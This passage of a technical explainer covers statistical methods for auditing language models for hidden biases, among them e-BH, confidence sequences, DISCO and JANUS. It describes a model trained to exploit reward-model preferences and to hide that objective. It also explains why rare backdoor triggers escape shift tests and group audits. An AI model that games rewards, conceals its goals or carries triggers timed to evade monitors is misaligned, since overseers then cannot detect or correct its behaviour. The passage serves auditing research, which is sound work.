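The auditor has to fix each stake before seeing the answer it applies to. With 59 picks in 100 questions, the best constant stake in hindsight is 18%, which would have turned 1 unit into 5.1. But a stake chosen in hindsight makes a profit on every result except an exact tie, so the expected payoff for a clean model is above 1 and the payoff is not an e-value. Polson and colleagues find the same flaw in some measures of evidence from the theory of data compression, which depend on the final sample size.

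Early stopping also exaggerates the size of an effect, because the auditor stops just after a run of results in the candidate's favour. A confidence sequence accounts for this by giving a range of plausible rates that remains valid whenever the auditor stops. To build one, the auditor tests every possible rate with a separate e-process and keeps the rates whose e-processes have stayed below 1/α.

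Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use confidence sequences to estimate a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. To narrow the range quickly, they use earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions. On some datasets, choosing questions at random worked better. One reason is that the bets have to be small when the selection rule makes some questions very unlikely to be chosen.

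### Reporting a list of names with e-BH

An auditor who is listing names to recheck can limit the FDR instead of the family-wise error rate. Wang and Ramdas adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values for this purpose and called the result e-BH. With K candidates and an FDR limit of α, the auditor sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank i whose e-value is at least

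K / (α × i)

The auditor then reports the top i candidates. With 100 candidates and a limit of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 100/0.1 = 1,000. Two findings need at least 500 each, and ten need at least 100 each.

To prove that the expected share of false findings is at most α, suppose the auditor reports R names. Each has an e-value of at least K/(α × R), so 1/R, the amount that one false name adds to the share of false findings, is at most α/K times that name's e-value. The share of false findings is therefore at most α/K times the sum of all the unaffected candidates' e-values. There are at most K of these e-values, each with an expected value of at most 1, so the expected share is at most α.

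This argument holds however the candidates are related, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are related. An auditor can therefore use e-BH even when the model must pick one candidate from the whole list, a case where Benjamini-Hochberg guarantees FDR control only with its stricter thresholds. According to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), every procedure that controls the FDR is equivalent to e-BH with some choice of e-values.

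The proof also holds if the auditor leaves candidates off the list for any reason, even after seeing the results, as long as those that remain meet the threshold for the shorter list. Suppose that four candidates have e-values of 900, 400, 300 and 260. All four pass, because the threshold for a list of four is 250. If the auditor then publishes only the first, the threshold rises to 1,000 and that candidate no longer qualifies.

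The auditor can account for prior suspicion by giving each candidate a weight before the search, with the weights adding up to 100, and later multiplying each e-value by its candidate's weight. If ten high-priority principals have weights of 5.5 and the other 90 have weights of 0.5, a lone finding needs an e-value of 182 if it is among the ten and 2,000 if it is among the others.

Wang and Ramdas also show that if an unaffected candidate's expected e-value is at most 1 + ε rather than 1, the FDR limit becomes α × (1 + ε). For example, if a clean model picks every candidate 52% of the time and the stakes are 30%, the expected e-value grows by 1.2% per question and reaches 3.3 after 100 questions, which raises the FDR limit from 10% to 33%.

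### The cost of converting p-values

An auditor who has already calculated p-values can convert them into e-values with a function known as a calibrator. One common choice is

e = 0.5 × p^(−0.5)

For an unaffected candidate, a p-value is at best spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of this function over that range is exactly 1. But the conversion loses a lot of evidence. A p-value of 0.001, which is enough for a lone finding with Benjamini-Hochberg, becomes an e-value of only 16. An e-value of 1,000 requires a p-value of 0.00000025.

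The difference is large in practice. With 100 candidates, 100 questions each and an FDR limit of 10%, a lone principal needs this many picks:

| Method | Requirement | Picks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg | p ≤ 0.001 | 66 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | p ≤ 0.00019 | 69 |
| e-BH with bets on a 65% preference | e ≥ 1,000 | 69 |
| e-BH with converted p-values | p ≤ 0.00000025 | 76 |

Betting directly needs no more picks than the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which also works however the tests depend on one another, and it lets the auditor stop early. Converting p-values needs seven more picks and doesn't make it safe to check them repeatedly.

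Wang and Ramdas show how to recover part of the loss when the distribution of the p-values under the null hypothesis is known. Their method, called boosting, uses the fact that e-BH depends only on which of certain thresholds each e-value reaches. For this calibrator and an FDR limit of 10%, the auditor can multiply every e-value by 4.5 without weakening the guarantee. The required p-value then rises to 0.000005, and the number of picks falls to 73.

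### Stopping many tests together

Combining e-BH with early stopping raises two further problems. One is that a finding can disappear as more answers arrive. Suppose two candidates have e-values of 600 and 550, so both pass the threshold of 500 for two findings. After a few more questions, the second falls to 450. The first is still at 600, but it now needs 1,000 to pass on its own, so the auditor loses both findings.

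*Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) argues that researchers should never lose a finding by collecting more data. It considers using each e-process's highest value so far instead of its current value. This works for a single candidate, because Ville's inequality covers the maximum, and for e-BH if the candidates are independent. But in one example with two dependent hypotheses, the FDR rose to about 1.08 times its limit.

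Tavyrikov and colleagues restore the guarantee by shrinking each maximum with a function called an adjuster. The simplest one takes the square root and subtracts 1, so a lone finding that would otherwise need an e-value of 1,000 needs about a million. With their other example, it needs about 140,000, which takes roughly 110 more questions than reaching 1,000 for a 65% preference. An auditor who uses the fixed limit of 2,000 for each candidate doesn't need an adjuster, because that limit doesn't depend on the other candidates.

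The other problem arises when results for one candidate influence when the auditor stops testing another. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* that a candidate's e-process may be valid when the auditor looks only at that candidate's data, but not when the auditor also looks at the other candidates' data. Suppose the auditor asks the model the same question about firm A today and firm B tomorrow. If the question's wording favours all candidates, the answer about A gives information about the next answer for B, so the bet on B is no longer fair.

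Their condition for avoiding this is that, given the current question, the answers don't depend on anything that happened before, though they may depend on one another within the same round. An auditor can nearly meet this condition by starting a new conversation for every query and asking each question about all the candidates in the same round. A service that remembers earlier conversations, or changes its model during the audit, could violate it.

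If the condition holds, the auditor can move queries from weak candidates to promising ones and stop at any time. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) confirms that e-BH still controls the FDR when earlier results determine where the next observations come from.

### A test for changes in behaviour

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to the problem of a regulator who has certified a model and later wants to check that its behaviour hasn't changed. The regulator keeps the certified version, sends the same prompts to it and the current version, and scores every answer between 0 and 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two versions' score distributions is at most a tolerance, ε.

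A small neural network places the bets. It learns from earlier batches which scores are more typical of the reference than of the current model, and assigns each possible score a number φ between −0.5 and 0.5. If the reference's answer to a prompt has score b and the current model's has score b′, the evidence is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

Dividing by exp(ε) cancels the profit that a permitted difference would bring. The regulator raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/α.

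To test the method without a tolerance, Richter and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, producing ten altered versions of each. Using prompts designed to draw out toxic text, they detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. Larger changes took fewer prompts to detect. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%. This only weakly confirms the method's guarantee, which rests on the proof, because they ran just 24 repetitions per model.

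The tolerance lets the regulator ignore harmless changes. The strictest tolerance Richter and colleagues set, 0.0038, was the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. At low tolerances, their tests of 4,000 prompts always detected all five versions of Llama 3 that they had trained on unrelated tasks. In a separate test of translation quality, they compared Llama 3 with a better translation model and usually detected the difference within 100 prompts.

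At two of the tolerance settings, 3 of 24 tests (12.5%) raised an alarm about a model whose estimated distance was within the tolerance. The intended rate was 5%, but even at that rate, three or more alarms in 24 tests would occur about 12% of the time, so chance could explain the excess. The distances were also estimates, so some of these alarms may have been correct.

Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger and the model responds to 70% of those, only 0.07% of its answers change. The distance is then at most 0.0007, well within the strictest tolerance, so the test would correctly treat the model as unchanged. If the tolerance were zero, each triggered response could at most double the evidence, so reaching 20 would take at least five such responses, which would require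 about 7,100 prompts on average.

### Testing whether any candidate has an effect

Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) later extended sequential auditing to many streams of data at once in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*. They test the null hypothesis that a system behaves as intended in every stream. In a loyalty search, each candidate would be a stream, so the method would test all candidates together and could stop early.

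According to Bharti and colleagues, earlier sequential tests of language models, including the one for behavioural shifts, handled several streams with a Bonferroni correction. With k streams, this means raising an alarm when the evidence in any one of them reaches k/α, which ignores the evidence in all the others. They compare it with three ways of combining the evidence:

- The average of all the e-processes, with an alarm at 1/α.
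- Their product, also with an alarm at 1/α.
- A balanced version, which puts half of the initial unit on the average and half on the product.

The product works well when many streams show an effect. Suppose the model picks each of 100 candidates 55% of the time, and the auditor stakes 10% on each answer. The value for any single candidate would typically take hundreds of questions to reach 20, but the product typically reaches 20 after six questions per candidate.

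When only one candidate is a real principal, the product is nearly useless. If the model picks that candidate 65% of the time and each of the other 99 half the time, and the stakes are 30%, losses on the 99 typically shrink the product about a hundredfold each round. The average works much better in this case, because the losing streams can reduce it by no more than their share of the initial unit.

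Bharti and colleagues derive upper bounds on the average time to an alarm. For many streams and a very small α, the leading terms are:

| Method | One stream has an effect | All streams have an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) + ln k |
| Average | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) |
| Product | ln(1/α) + k ln k | (1/k) × ln(1/α) |
| Balanced | ln(1/α) + ln k | (1/k) × ln(1/α) |

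The 1/k in the last column overstates the gain for ordinary values of α. Their tests use adaptive bets, so the full bound for the product includes the time needed to learn good stakes, and part of that time doesn't shrink as the number of streams grows.

The simulations used 250 streams and a significance level of 1%. On a scale from −1 to 1, affected streams had a mean of 0.1 and unaffected ones had a mean of zero. When only a few streams were affected (the paper gives the share as both 5% and 1%), Bonferroni and the average raised an alarm fastest, and the product had raised none after 1,000 rounds. With 30% affected, all four methods took about 140 to 200 rounds. With 75% affected, the product took at most about 50 rounds, and Bonferroni and the average were slower. The balanced test was close to the fastest method each time.

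The results were similar for a medical image model whose predictions were biased for eight of ten groups of images. The product and the balanced test detected the bias first. After the researchers had corrected the bias in every group except colon endoscopy images, Bonferroni and the average detected the remaining bias fastest, with the balanced test close behind.

Multiplying e-values is safe only if the streams are independent, so a loyalty auditor should be careful with the product. Suppose two candidates always get the same answers. With stakes of 30%, each pair of answers multiplies the product by 1.69 or 0.49, which averages 1.09. After 100 questions, the product's expected value for a clean model is above 5,000 instead of 1. Shared questions could create a weaker version of this problem for all 100 candidates. The average remains valid under any dependence, and for a single principal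 it is about as fast as the balanced test.

The simulations count time in rounds, and each round takes one observation from every stream, so 50 rounds with 250 streams use 12,500 observations. An auditor who pays for each query and is searching for one principal can save most of that cost by dropping weak candidates early, as in Wald's test.

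## When the search writes its own hypotheses

Many auditors start without a list of candidates. They read a model's answers, notice something odd and then ask whether it is real. They can't test the idea on the same answers that suggested it.

Suppose an auditor asks a clean model 1,000 forced-choice questions about one firm, 50 in each of 20 industries. The model picks the firm half the time overall, but 32 times out of 50 in shipping. The p-value for those 50 answers is 0.032. Yet a clean model will reach 32 picks in at least one of the 20 industries 48% of the time, and the auditor would have suspected any industry where that happened. Fifty new questions about shipping give a fair test, because the auditor has named the industry in advance. A clean model has a 3.2% chance of reaching 32 picks on those questions.

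If the auditor had considered only the 20 industries, correcting for 20 tests would also work. But someone who reads 1,000 answers also notices and dismisses many other patterns, in the wording of the questions, the language or the user's job, without counting them. Counting only the reported hypotheses therefore understates how many the auditor tried. Suppose an AI agent looks through 200 independent patterns in a clean model's answers and reports the ten strongest. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests sets the threshold at 0.005. On average, one of the 200 patterns will pass, and the chance that at least one does is 63%.

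### Exploring on one set, confirming on another

The basic remedy is to split the queries into an exploration set and a confirmation set. The auditor may read anything, try any number of patterns and follow hunches on the exploration set. The auditor then writes down a short list of hypotheses and tests each one on new prompts in the confirmation set. As in a two-stage screen, the correction for multiple testing covers only the hypotheses on this list.

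With ten hypotheses and a family-wise error rate of 5%, the threshold for each is 0.005. The power formula used earlier then gives about 127 new questions per hypothesis, or 1,270 in all, to detect a 65% preference with 80% power.

The written hypothesis has to specify which prompts it covers, how to score the answers and which direction the effect should take. A hypothesis like "The model is biased about shipping" lets the auditor choose a favourable measure later. If the auditor rewrites the hypothesis after seeing the confirmation answers, those answers become exploration data, and the new version needs a new set of confirmation answers. Madras and colleagues say that finding methods that would allow such rewriting is an open problem.

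### JANUS and its shuffled decoys

The decoy method that Repantis and colleagues compared with Benjamini-Hochberg is called JANUS. It looks for patterns in a model's errors, such as a higher error rate on long questions, and works as follows:

1. Fix a list of yes/no properties before looking at the errors, and divide the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. On the discovery set, compute the difference in error rate between examples with and without each property.
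3. Create decoys by choosing properties at random and shuffling their yes/no labels among the examples. A decoy has as many "yes" labels as the original property, but any link with the errors is due to chance.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the estimated false discovery proportion is at most 10%, and keep the real properties whose differences reach it.
5. Report a property only if its difference on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

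With L real properties and K decoys, of which R and D reach the threshold, the estimated false discovery proportion is

(L / K) × D / max(1, R)

The numerator estimates how many real properties would reach the threshold by chance. For example, if 2 of 200 decoys reach it, about 0.1 of 10 real properties should reach it by chance. If four actually reach it, the estimate is 0.1/4, or 2.5%.

A loyalty auditor could use the same procedure to look for an activation condition. The properties would describe the prompts (for example, whether the user works for a government), and the outcome would be a pick for the candidate instead of an error.

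JANUS cannot guarantee a limit on the FDR, partly because, with few decoys, all of them may fall short of a threshold that chance could easily reach, and the estimate is then zero. The table shows how often each method reported a false finding on the shuffled datasets described earlier. Its last column comes from simulated audits of the same size, in which one property truly raised the error rate from 40% to 50%:

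| Audit | Properties | Decoys | False report, JANUS | False report, Benjamini-Hochberg | JANUS confirms the real property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 10 | 200 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 100 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 100 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The false-report columns give the chance that at least one finding remains after the holdout check. Both methods used the same holdout check. Benjamini-Hochberg had an FDR limit of 10%.

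JANUS did worst on LongBench v2, a public benchmark, because that audit had few decoys for its many properties. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a lone property passes the discovery stage only if its difference is larger than every decoy's. If all 141 differences were independent draws from the same distribution, the largest would belong to a real property 41/141, or 29%, of the time. The measured rate of false discoveries before the holdout check was 23%. In a separate run, increasing the decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut the rate of false reports after the check from 8.4% to 3.7%. Decoys need no new queries, so an auditor has little reason to use only 100.

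The holdout check is also weak with only 60 examples. If a property has no effect and splits them evenly, the two halves will still differ by at least 10 points in the required direction about a quarter of the time.

The low power in the last column comes mostly from small sample sizes. Even a single test, planned in advance at a threshold of 0.05, needs about 385 examples in each group to detect a rise from 40% to 50% with 80% power. The LongBench v2 audit had 55 examples for discovery in total. In that audit, the real difference would have to be 46 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. The lack of findings from JANUS on the two public benchmarks is very weak evidence that the model's errors followed no pattern.

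It did confirm six patterns in the linked tables, where the researchers had deliberately made some questions harder. The error rate was 65% on questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the others. Five of the six patterns involved long chains, so they were largely the same finding. Such repetition matters for any method that limits the FDR, because counting one true pattern five times allows the method to accept a false finding and stay within its limit, without telling the auditor anything new.

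### Why the number of hypotheses must not depend on the results

JANUS needs its list of properties in advance, but an agent that invents hypotheses as it goes doesn't know how many it will test. The e-BH procedure requires that number because the evidence needed for a finding is proportional to it.

Setting the evidence threshold by the number of hypotheses actually tested can break the FDR guarantee. Suppose an auditor tests hypotheses about a clean model one at a time, with an FDR limit of 10%, and stops at the first finding. The evidence needed is 10 for the first hypothesis, 20 for the second, 30 for the third and so on. With all-or-nothing bets, the auditor can reach these thresholds with probabilities 1/10, 1/20 and 1/30. If the auditor tests up to 100 hypotheses, the chance of a false report is 41% instead of 10%. The guarantee fails because the auditor stops when the evidence for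 a false hypothesis happens to be high, which keeps the number tested, and therefore the threshold, low in those cases.

The simple solution is to fix a maximum number of hypotheses beforehand and always correct for that number. If the maximum is 100 and the auditor tests only 25, every finding needs four times as much evidence as it would with a maximum of 25.

### DISCO step by step

Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, designed DISCO so that an auditor can safely use the number actually tested. They restrict what the search can learn from the answers while it decides what to test next:

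1. A selector, which can be a language model, proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one. It sees the earlier hypotheses, the queries and a coarse label for the evidence on each, but never the model's answers.
2. The system sends a batch of new queries about the chosen hypothesis and calculates a p-value from the answers.
3. It converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies the hypothesis's running evidence by it.
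4. If the evidence reaches a fixed ceiling, or the hypothesis has had its maximum number of batches, the system freezes the hypothesis and never queries it again.
5. When the query budget runs out, the system applies e-BH using the number of hypotheses tested.

In the experiments with language and image models, the ceiling was 50 and the maximum was three batches. The selector saw only whether the evidence for a hypothesis was below 0.99, between 0.99 and 50, or above 50. Hypotheses below 0.99 received no further queries.

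Each hypothesis thus gets its evidence from queries sent after it was written, as in a confirmation set. Because the labels are coarse, the number of hypotheses doesn't depend on the details of any one hypothesis's evidence. Some dependence remains through the labels, and the proof has to account for it.

The proof also assumes that the p-values of a hypothesis with no effect follow a known distribution, and that each answer depends only on its own query. The known distribution makes it possible to simulate two quantities for such a hypothesis. P is the probability that its evidence reaches the ceiling within the allowed batches. A is its average final evidence if it stays below the ceiling, taking the highest average over the possible numbers of batches. If α is the level used in e-BH and M is the maximum possible number of hypotheses, the bound available before the search is

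FDR ≤ α × A + M × P

With the calibrator 0.5 × p^(−0.5), a ceiling of 50 and three batches, A is 0.99 and P is 0.00068. For up to 40 hypotheses and α = 0.10, the bound is 0.099 + 0.027, or 12.6%. To guarantee 10%, the auditor would have to run e-BH at a level of about 7.4%.

Another bound becomes available after the search. It has two parts:

- With probability at least 1 − M × P, no hypothesis without an effect has reached the ceiling.
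- When that is so, the average share of false findings is at most α times ε. To get ε, the auditor adds up the average final evidence expected for each hypothesis that stayed below the ceiling, and divides by the number tested.

If 10 of 40 hypotheses reached the ceiling, ε is about 0.7, because those 10 add nothing to the sum. The auditor can then run e-BH at a level of about 14% and still keep the conditional FDR at 10%. This lowers the evidence threshold for every finding, but the guarantee is weaker. In the experiments, its probability of failing was about 3% on average.

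The settings suit a search for many patterns. With 40 hypotheses and a level of 10%, a lone finding needs evidence of 400, but the system stops querying a hypothesis once its evidence reaches 50. A single real principal would pass only if its last batch raised its evidence far above 50, or if at least seven other hypotheses also reached 50. An auditor searching for one principal should set a much higher stopping threshold and allow more batches.

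### What the DISCO experiments measured

The experiments concerned ordinary patterns, not planted triggers. In one task, an AI agent looked for dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. In others, it looked for situations where a model avoids hedging words or draws cats of one colour unusually often. The agent always knew which behaviour to look for and had to find when it occurred. A loyalty auditor who knew the principal but not the activation condition would face a similar problem, although the condition might be much rarer.

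The researchers tested each reported pattern on 100 new queries and counted it as a true discovery if the new p-value was at most 0.05. They estimated the false discovery rate (FDR) mainly with the Storey estimator. When a pattern isn't real, its p-value is above 0.5 half the time, so doubling the share of p-values above 0.5 estimates the share of false findings.

The high FDRs mentioned at the start, roughly 0.4 to 0.95, are averages across tasks for five methods in which an agent reported whatever it judged convincing. Rates varied widely within a method, so a single figure for how often AI investigators are wrong would mean little. One method, which adapted its queries to earlier answers, had an FDR of 0.08 on the recipe task with a Claude model as the investigator and 0.83 with a Gemini model.

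The researchers then added e-BH as a wrapper. Each method used half of its queries to propose patterns and the other half to test them. This brought the FDR down to around the 10% target but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. The table compares several methods, including an investigator agent that keeps a research log:

| Method | True discoveries, text | FDR, text | True discoveries, images | FDR, images |
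|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, no test | 4.0 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| e-BH with a preset maximum | 4.4 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.00 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0.00 | 6.9 | 0.01 |
| Report at evidence of 10, no correction | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 0.01 |

DISCO found more true patterns on average than the other methods with a guarantee, and its estimated FDR stayed far below 10%. It did poorly on one task, identifying when a model draws accurate reflections, where it found only about one true pattern per search, compared with 2.3 for the untested investigator agent.

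Hiding the answers from the selector did not seem to reduce the number of true patterns found. In the text tasks, the version with coarse labels found 8.9, compared with 5.3 for a variant that let the selector see the answers but required a stricter bound. In the image tasks, the two were about equal.

The last row of the table shows that a rule without correction for the number of hypotheses can do well when real patterns are common. In a simulation where they were rare, the same kind of rule exceeded its FDR target, while DISCO did not. A search for one principal among many candidates is much more like that simulation.

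Some wrapped methods missed the 10% target on the image tasks. One that asked the model about its own behaviour had an FDR of 0.29 on one task (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.42). Madras and colleagues suggest that some of the method's hypotheses were too vague to test properly. The guarantee applies to the test the system ran on particular prompts, so a claim such as "the model favours this firm in logistics" may not hold on other logistics prompts.

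### Chasing failures with a valid test

DISCO keeps separate evidence for each hypothesis, but an auditor who only wants to know whether a model fails somewhere can pool the evidence from every hypothesis tried. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that does this for auditors who choose each case after seeing the earlier results.

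The null hypothesis is that the model meets a minimum standard in every group that makes up at least a given share of inputs, such as 5%. The auditor picks a group that looks weak, draws a case from it at random, and bets that the model will do worse than the standard. As in the earlier betting tests, the auditor can report a failure at the 5% level when the evidence reaches 20. The auditor doesn't need to correct for the number of groups tried, because all the bets update the same measure of evidence.

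Suppose the standard is 83% accuracy and the auditor bets on 73%. Each error multiplies the evidence by 0.27/0.17, or 1.59, and each correct answer by 0.73/0.83, or 0.88. In a group where the model is right only 58% of the time, the evidence reaches 20 after about 25 cases. The result doesn't identify the group, because several groups may have contributed to the evidence.

In practice, the auditor loses money while learning where the model is weak. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide the initial stake among bets that start at different times, so some money is left when the search finds a bad group. Their most powerful version also uses adaptive betting.

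The automated auditor turns each query into numbers that represent its meaning and trains a set of small neural networks to predict the model's score on it. After every new result, it retrains the networks and draws the next case from the 5% of queries with the lowest predicted scores. If those predicted scores meet the standard, it samples more widely, favouring queries that could still score badly given the uncertainty in the predictions.

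The researchers simulated a model that did worse on chemistry questions, particularly advanced ones. The adaptive auditor detected the weakness much more often than auditors that fixed their sampling plan in advance. An auditor given the weak group from the start needed only 15 to 25 cases to detect it. The researchers also ran each method 100 times on a simulated model with no weak group. No method reported one, which is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 3%.

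They also audited a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 individual categories. The auditor wasn't given each query's category, yet it sampled the less accurate categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled.

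The method can also pass a model. It tests a second null hypothesis, that the auditor's own strategy will find a failing group within a set number of cases. The researchers prove that no valid test can do better than guessing before that number is reached, so the auditor has to wait until then. The auditor then bets that later cases meet the standard, and the model passes if the evidence from these bets reaches 20.

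How much a pass shows about a model depends on the auditor's search strategy. In the simulations, the fixed sampling plans often passed models that had a weak group. Zhou and colleagues note that these results are mathematically correct, since the models did pass those audits, but that people could mistake them for proof of robustness. A pass is evidence about the whole model only if the auditor's strategy is certain to find a failing group eventually and the budget is large.

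The test does not cover rare triggers. If one query in 1,000 contains a trigger, triggered queries can make up at most 2% of any group that includes 5% of all queries. A model with such a backdoor can meet the standard in every such group, so a pass would be the correct result.

### How auditing games score wrong guesses

Researchers often compare auditors by asking them to investigate a model with a planted behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind auditing game with a model they had trained to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. Reward models are programs that score answers during training. The researchers taught the model 52 fictional preferences of these programs, including one for chocolate in recipes, and trained it to hide its objective.

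Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams that had its training data discovered the documents about the fictional preferences. The fourth could only send prompts, like a black-box loyalty auditor, and failed after more than 70 hours, having identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

A report counted as correct if it explained that the model was exploiting these supposed preferences and identified more than 90% of them. Neither criterion penalised incorrect entries on a team's list. Teams were told to find as many related behaviours as they could, so by these criteria a longer list could only help.

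Some teams followed false leads. Two investigated why the model gave the year as 2025, and others looked for coded messages in the irrelevant statistics it added to its answers. Both oddities were real and would have reappeared in a confirmation set. Testing on fresh data helps an auditor rule out patterns that arose by chance, but not real patterns unrelated to the hidden objective.

AuditBench, the set of 56 model organisms, replaces the teams with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues tell the agent to identify the planted behaviour and then narrow its findings to ten predictions. A run succeeds if a language-model judge decides that any of the ten matches the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

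A successful run can therefore contain nine wrong predictions. If every successful list had exactly one correct entry, only 5.8% of all predictions made with the best tool would be right. The true figure could be higher because several entries may describe the same behaviour, but the score doesn't measure this.

With ten guesses, the agent can also succeed by luck. The models share 14 behaviours, so someone who knew the list and always submitted the same ten would succeed 71% of the time without asking a question. The agent doesn't have the list, but common guesses such as flattery or self-promotion could still sometimes be right. A researcher could estimate how often this happens by comparing the predictions from each existing run with the behaviours planted in the other models.

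Sheshadri and colleagues describe how false evidence misleads the agent. One tool alters a model's internal activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often confess to problems they don't have. With this tool, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The lower rate reflects time wasted on false leads, but not any wrong accusations that followed.

The researchers also checked for unintended behaviours by having a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations. The scan found one real one. In 20.3% of the transcripts, a model continued past the end of its own answer and wrote the user's reply. A mistake in the training data had caused this, and the researchers corrected it and retrained the models. The scan also flagged several other behaviours, but the researchers could not reliably reproduce them, and they appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 new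 samples. Without those samples, these behaviours, which were probably accidents, would have looked as convincing as the real fault.

Some of the agent's other predictions may correctly describe oddities that the original model already had, which the researchers did not remove. A prediction that misses the planted behaviour is therefore not always a false positive.

Every AuditBench target has a planted behaviour, and so did the single model used in the blind auditing game, so neither can show how often an auditor would accuse a clean model. An agent that expects a planted behaviour and has to make ten predictions would probably make ten about a clean model too. To measure this, researchers could include clean models, let the agent answer that it found nothing, and deduct points for every accusation that fails on new prompts.
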